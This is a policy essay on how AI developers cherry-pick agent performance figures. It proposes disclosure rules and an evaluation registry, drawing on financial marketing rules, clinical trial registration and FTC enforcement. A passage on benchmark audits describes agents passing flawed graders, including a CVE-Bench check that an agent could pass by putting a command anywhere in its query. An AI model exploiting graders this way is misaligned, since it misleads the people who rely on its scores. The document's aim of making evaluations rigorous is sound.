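The Marketing Rule's condition for third-party ratings also suits leaderboards. An adviser that advertises a rating must disclose who produced it, its date, the period it covers, and whether the adviser paid in connection with it. The adviser must also reasonably believe that any survey behind the rating made unfavorable answers as easy to give as favorable ones. SEC examiners wrote about compliance with this condition in December 2025, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser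 Marketing Rule*. A developer that quotes its agent's leaderboard rank should give the same details, along with the exact version ranked and the number of variants it tested privately.

### Where the comparison fails

Finance relies on long records because it can only get more data by waiting for more years of returns. Developers replace agent versions within months, so a rule that required a long history would produce accurate figures about versions no longer sold. Agents can be tested on more tasks instead, so the proposal asks for 100 tasks by one version, which is enough for most purchases.

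Investment returns are also measured in one unit, so 7% means the same thing at every firm, and markets set the price of most investments. With agents, somebody has to decide whether the work is good enough, and a lenient grader can raise a success rate more than any selection of attempts can. Two developers could follow every rule in the table and still publish figures that nobody can compare, because their tasks and graders differ.

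Omitting an account is harder to hide than omitting an attempt. The client knows the account exists, and a bank or broker usually holds the assets and keeps its own records. An internal attempt may leave no trace outside the developer. If the developer rents its model from another company, a checker can compare the log with the bills, but a developer that runs its own model has no such outside record. Verification should therefore matter more for agents than for funds, and it will often be weaker.

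Attempts also take so little effort that a developer can use them to pad an agent's record. A manager can't easily create a hundred profitable accounts to improve a composite, but a developer could add a hundred trivial tasks overnight. If an agent succeeds at 40 of 100 real tasks and at all 100 trivial ones, its success rate rises from 40% to 70%. The defence is to have someone else draw the tasks at random from the declared class and to count only one attempt at each.

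Simulated results deserve less suspicion for agents than in finance. The designer of a backtest already knows how the past turned out, whereas a sandbox can contain tasks that neither the developer nor the model has seen. A sandbox score on fresh tasks may be better evidence than a few real jobs the developer picked. Developers should still report it separately from results on real jobs, because a sandbox usually lacks the vague requests, broken logins and half-documented software that make real work difficult.

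The SEC estimated that complying with the performance conditions in its rule would cost advisers about $673 million in the first year, or roughly $52,000 for each of the 13,038 advisers it expected the most widely applicable conditions to affect. Counting attempts should cost a developer much less, since software can log them automatically. Grading them is the expensive part, so a small company might reasonably publish results for one task class and make no claim about the rest.

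### A headline and its replacement

Mendwell is an invented coding agent. Its developer's original headline combines a sandbox score with a clip of one good run, and both are genuine:

> **Mendwell fixes 92% of bugs. Watch it repair a checkout page in 11 minutes.**

Under the proposed rules, the developer would publish this instead:

> Mendwell 2.3, the version now on sale, attempted 120 bug reports once each in August 2026. An outside firm randomly drew 30 reports from each of four customer companies, choosing from all those that the companies' engineers had closed within a day. The developer had announced this task class in July and excluded no reports. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each fix accepted 78 of Mendwell's (65%). Mendwell produced 66 of these without human help (55%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 64%) and 12 after an engineer stepped in. The 42 failures include nine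 attempts that crashed or that staff cancelled. The success rate without help ranged from 37% to 70% across the four companies. At customer prices, the trial cost $3,200 ($720 for computing plus 31 hours of staff time at $80 an hour), or $41 per accepted fix. The developer had tried 14 earlier variants on other reports. The video shows one of the 66 unaided fixes, which took 11 minutes; the median was 48 minutes. The same version scored 92% on 200 sandbox tasks that the developer wrote, all with clear instructions and working tests. An auditor paid by the developer confirmed that the log contains every attempt billed to the trial account, but did not regrade the fixes.

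## Reporting rules for AI systems and whether disclosure works

AI developers have nothing as complete as GIPS, but several groups have written rules for reporting AI tests. Most of these rules serve a purpose other than preventing cherry-picking, such as helping outsiders judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They address some kinds of selection well and leave others out.

### Four sets of rules

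The most detailed rules are in STREAM, a standard for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, and a company's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several criteria concern how results are selected. The company must say how it sampled the model's answers, including whether it kept the best of N, and give the number of runs and representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum. It must also publish results from other test conditions or state that it tried none, which McCaslin and colleagues think may help combat "cherry-picking".

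Their sample answers show why the mean and maximum should be reported together. An imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. Luck alone would typically put the best of ten runs at about 60%, so a reader with all three figures can tell that the top run probably needs another explanation, which a reader with only the maximum could not. The explanation given is that the best run used a slightly different prompt.

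When a model is tested for its ability to help someone make weapons, a company that wants to release it benefits from a low score, so STREAM mainly guards against testers who don't try hard enough to draw out that ability. Best-of-N, which counts the best of several attempts, is the cautious choice in these tests because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. In a product announcement, it makes the agent look more capable than it is on a typical attempt.

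Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether the tasks require the ability being tested, whether the grader recognises success, and how the makers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. On the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed tasks because the correct response to an impossible request was to leave the booking alone.

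The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that it had run. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues report that using the checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

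That is a large correction, but it came from fixing the grader. A developer could follow the checklist and still run the repaired benchmark fifty times and publish the best score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers agents as well as models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March, and an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the draft in July.

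One of those comments, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), reviews each practice in the draft. The draft encourages testers to consider publishing results for individual tasks, to release transcripts, and to qualify their claims, but it treats the number of trials per task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to tell testers not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability. NIST's approach is reasonable for estimating an average success rate, but the Princeton researchers are right that measuring consistency requires repeated runs.

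*Best Practice* (2026), the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further on rejected variants. The network is a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union. Its guide tells testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. It also tells them to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another, and suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that is 100 to 150 tasks. For an agent that solves about half of them, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to between 4 and 5. Unlike the winner's curse, this extra error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The guide formally leaves agent tests to other documents but says many of its practices apply to them.

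The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the models that could pose the most serious risks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to be internally valid, hold up outside the test, and be reproducible.

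The safety chapter also guards against cherry-picking by requiring companies to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation when they report to the EU's AI Office. If an agent fails 40% of the time, five random attempts will all succeed only about 8% of the time (0.6^5). However, the samples go to the regulator, and the public gets at most a summary.

| What a reader wants to know | STREAM | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | NIST draft and international guide | EU code |
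|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of runs, and whether the score is a best-of-N | No count, only statistical uncertainty | Trials per task, balanced against cost | No set number, but results must be reproducible |
| Variants tried | Results under other test conditions, but no count | No specific rule | A record of settings tried and discarded | No count |
| Human help | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
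| Cost | Limits on time or tokens | No specific rule | A factor in planning the test | No public figure |
| Failures | The average alongside the maximum | Known flaws in the benchmark and their effects | Results for individual tasks, with full logs kept | Five random samples per evaluation, for the regulator |

The most serious gap for agents is on human help. The CRUX team recommends recording every intervention, but these rules are mainly for fully automated tests. They also apply to technical reports, so a developer could follow all of them and still lead its advertising with one video.

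### What companies disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three companies' reports with the STREAM criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria that applied, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any.

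Each report did worse than that combined total. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including what the others did. On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

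One of the seven unmet criteria was a full account of how the company got its results from the model, which is where a reader would learn about best-of-N sampling and limits on computing. No company clearly stated in its report what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

The reports came out before STREAM, so they show what companies chose to disclose, not whether the companies complied with a rule. Reed and colleagues had also helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to dispute their judgments.

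The virology test shows that a reporting choice can hide an improvement. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version where each question had one correct choice. When the test's makers ran a harder version, in which a model had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The makers published their advice only after that report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

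*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, assembled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt or sampling settings. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of those details and the developers 0.0%. Companies may have given some of the missing details in prose that nobody entered in the database, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

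The audit also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Another tester would therefore often get a different score from the one published.

Reuel and colleagues excluded pilot runs and other decisions made before a test from their database because published documents seldom record them. So even this audit can't show how many variants a developer tried. Neither study can show whether a reporting rule changes what companies do, since neither compares reports from before and after a rule took effect.

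### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has had reporting rules long enough to allow that comparison. A clinical trial usually measures many things, and researchers once had considerable freedom to choose afterwards which to emphasise. When researchers register a trial, they record its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, in a public database before they have results. The main American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

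*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute from 1970 to 2012. It included every trial that tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults and had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Expensive public trials like these usually get published whatever their results, so missing studies are less of a problem than in most research.

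Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

Chance is a poor explanation for a drop that large (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also checked two other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare the new treatment with an existing drug instead of a placebo, which would have made a positive result harder to get. Industry sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

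Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care improved greatly over those decades, so a new treatment had less room to help patients already taking effective drugs. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. And because every later trial had registered, the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

The later trials' other results do point to selection. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to report those measures as the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome are among the twelve. That is almost the same as the earlier rate. Switching outcomes could therefore have produced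 most of the difference without any change in the drugs, though this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did so.

Psychology offers a similar comparison. For a format called a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. The papers came from the same era, so changes over time, such as better background care or exhausted ideas, can't explain the gap. But researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier hypotheses, which would exaggerate the format's effect.

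Based on these studies, committing to a measure in advance probably reduces the number of inflated successes, though by less than the 49 points that the heart trials suggest. Most of the AI rules above only require researchers to describe their methods afterwards, and the evidence that this changes their behavior is weaker.

Reporting rules also have to be enforced. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% did so on time and 64% did so at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators hadn't imposed any.

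### What a registry of agent evaluations would need

A registry for agent evaluations would require developers to file an entry before the first scored run. The entry would specify the exact version of the agent, including its scaffold and settings, the kind of task and how tasks will be selected. It would also state the number of attempts, the budget, the permitted human help, the scoring rule and the date for posting results. The registry would keep the original entry visible after any change and mark any evaluation the developer abandoned. If a developer registered twelve evaluations and advertised three, anyone could see that nine were missing.

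Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places, and had to build a system to match the names. Without fixed identifiers, a developer could rename a failed agent and make its record hard to find.

Preregistration is easier to game for agents than for long clinical trials, such as a five-year heart trial, because evaluating an agent may take only an afternoon. A developer could run its agent on a benchmark, see a good score, and then register the same test and run it again. The registration date would be genuine, but it would be little evidence that the developer registered the test before knowing the result. To prevent this, someone else has to draw the tasks after the developer has registered and frozen the agent. The developer can still practice on similar tasks, but that is ordinary development.

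Frequent releases cause a different problem, because a developer may be selling another version by the time it has registered a plan, run it and published the results. The developer could register the procedure once and repeat it, with newly drawn tasks, for each version it wants to make claims about. If the trial of the invented agent Mendwell cost $3,200, repeating it every month would cost $38,400 a year. That is affordable for a company with many customers but a lot for two people with a prototype. A developer could save money by testing only every third version, as long as it didn't advertise the old success rate as the new version's.

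Some judgments are also hard to write down in advance. Reed and colleagues accept that companies weigh several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model is dangerous. They suggest that companies publish an indicative set of results that would raise concern, which they could revise if they explained the change. A claim about ordinary performance is easier to write down, since a developer can say beforehand that it will report the share of 100 bug fixes that reviewers accept.

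Preregistration is easiest when an outsider does the testing, because the developer hands over the model on a known date. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice and describes it as reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before setting up the model for testing.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It starts with models that interpret images and text, not with agents. Hidden data would stop developers from rehearsing on the test itself, but a company could still test five models and announce only one. The organisers would therefore still need to publish a list of everything companies submitted.

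### False claims and selected truths

Regulators have acted against companies that made false claims about their AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had never built such a system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the claim. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

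The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, brought several cases in 2025. It ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. In August it sued Air AI, which marketed conversational AI to small businesses as a replacement for sales staff. That suit was mainly about the company's promises on earnings and refunds.

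The FTC's case against Workado is the most relevant to benchmark scores. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, barely better than chance, and that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim. An agent can likewise score well on a narrow set of tasks and fail on others, so this kind of order could apply to some inflated claims about agents.

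The most serious case came in April 2025, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site, which would have made it an early agent. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $42 million on this claim while the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. If this is right, Saniger misled investors by hiding human labour rather than by cherry-picking demonstrations.

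In each of these cases, the authorities could point to a statement they considered false or unsupported, but a selected demonstration may not contain one. If an agent completes one purchase in fifty without help, a company can film that purchase and truthfully say "our agent bought these shoes by itself". A viewer who then expects the agent to work most of the time has been misled.

Advertising law offers some protection against cherry-picked demonstrations. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, and its endorsement guides deal with a similar problem. If an advertisement features a customer with exceptional results, the FTC assumes viewers will expect similar results. The advertiser must either have evidence that such results are typical or clearly state what buyers can generally expect, and a small "results not typical" notice usually isn't enough. For agents, this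 would mean showing the ordinary success rate next to the clip. Because the guides are about endorsements, it's less certain how they would apply to a company's video of its own product. The SEC's Marketing Rule already covers selected results directly, but only for investment advisers.

To prove such a case, a regulator would also need records of the failures, and a developer that never logged them would have little to hand over. Requiring developers to keep these records may therefore do more good than another ban on misleading claims.

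### Objections to disclosure

A reporting rule can require developers to disclose how many times they scored any version of an agent on the tasks behind the published figure. This avoids counting development trials, which developers can reasonably say nobody knows how to do. If an engineer changes a prompt thirty times in a morning, it isn't obvious whether that makes thirty variants or one. But if the final tasks were new and the developer used them once, the thirty edits don't bias the result. That leaves only the number of separate final tests to count, which a registry would show.

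A company may have good reason to keep a prompt or scaffold secret from rivals, but disclosing how many variants it tried gives away very little. McCaslin and colleagues let a company leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for the testing. This works only if that body sees the full logs and is free to report unfavorable findings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also separates what testers should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer.

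Developers have more reason to withhold success rates for each kind of task, because these rates show rivals where an agent is weak. But they are also what buyers most need to know, so secrecy isn't a good enough reason to leave them out.

Rules can also be harder on small developers. If an attempt costs $5, running 100 tasks five times each, as the Princeton researchers would like, costs $2,500 instead of $500, before grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it doesn't yet know which steps testers with little money should put first. It makes sense to keep the steps that cost almost nothing, such as stating the version, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Repeated runs and outside graders can wait until the company makes a claim that depends on them. ISED would likewise scale its expectations to a system's risk and likely impact.

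Reporting itself needn't take long. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Small developers may gain the most from a credible report because, like the smaller hedge funds that comply with GIPS, they have to earn buyers' trust.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming. A company could truthfully report ten runs after discarding an earlier batch of ten, or declare a class of tasks so narrow that its agent can hardly fail. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. Specific questions make evasion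 easier to spot, but someone still has to check the answers.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Only nine had reported everything correctly. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration let anyone find the switched outcomes by comparing a trial's registration with its published report, but the journals often didn't require corrections, even though they could have.
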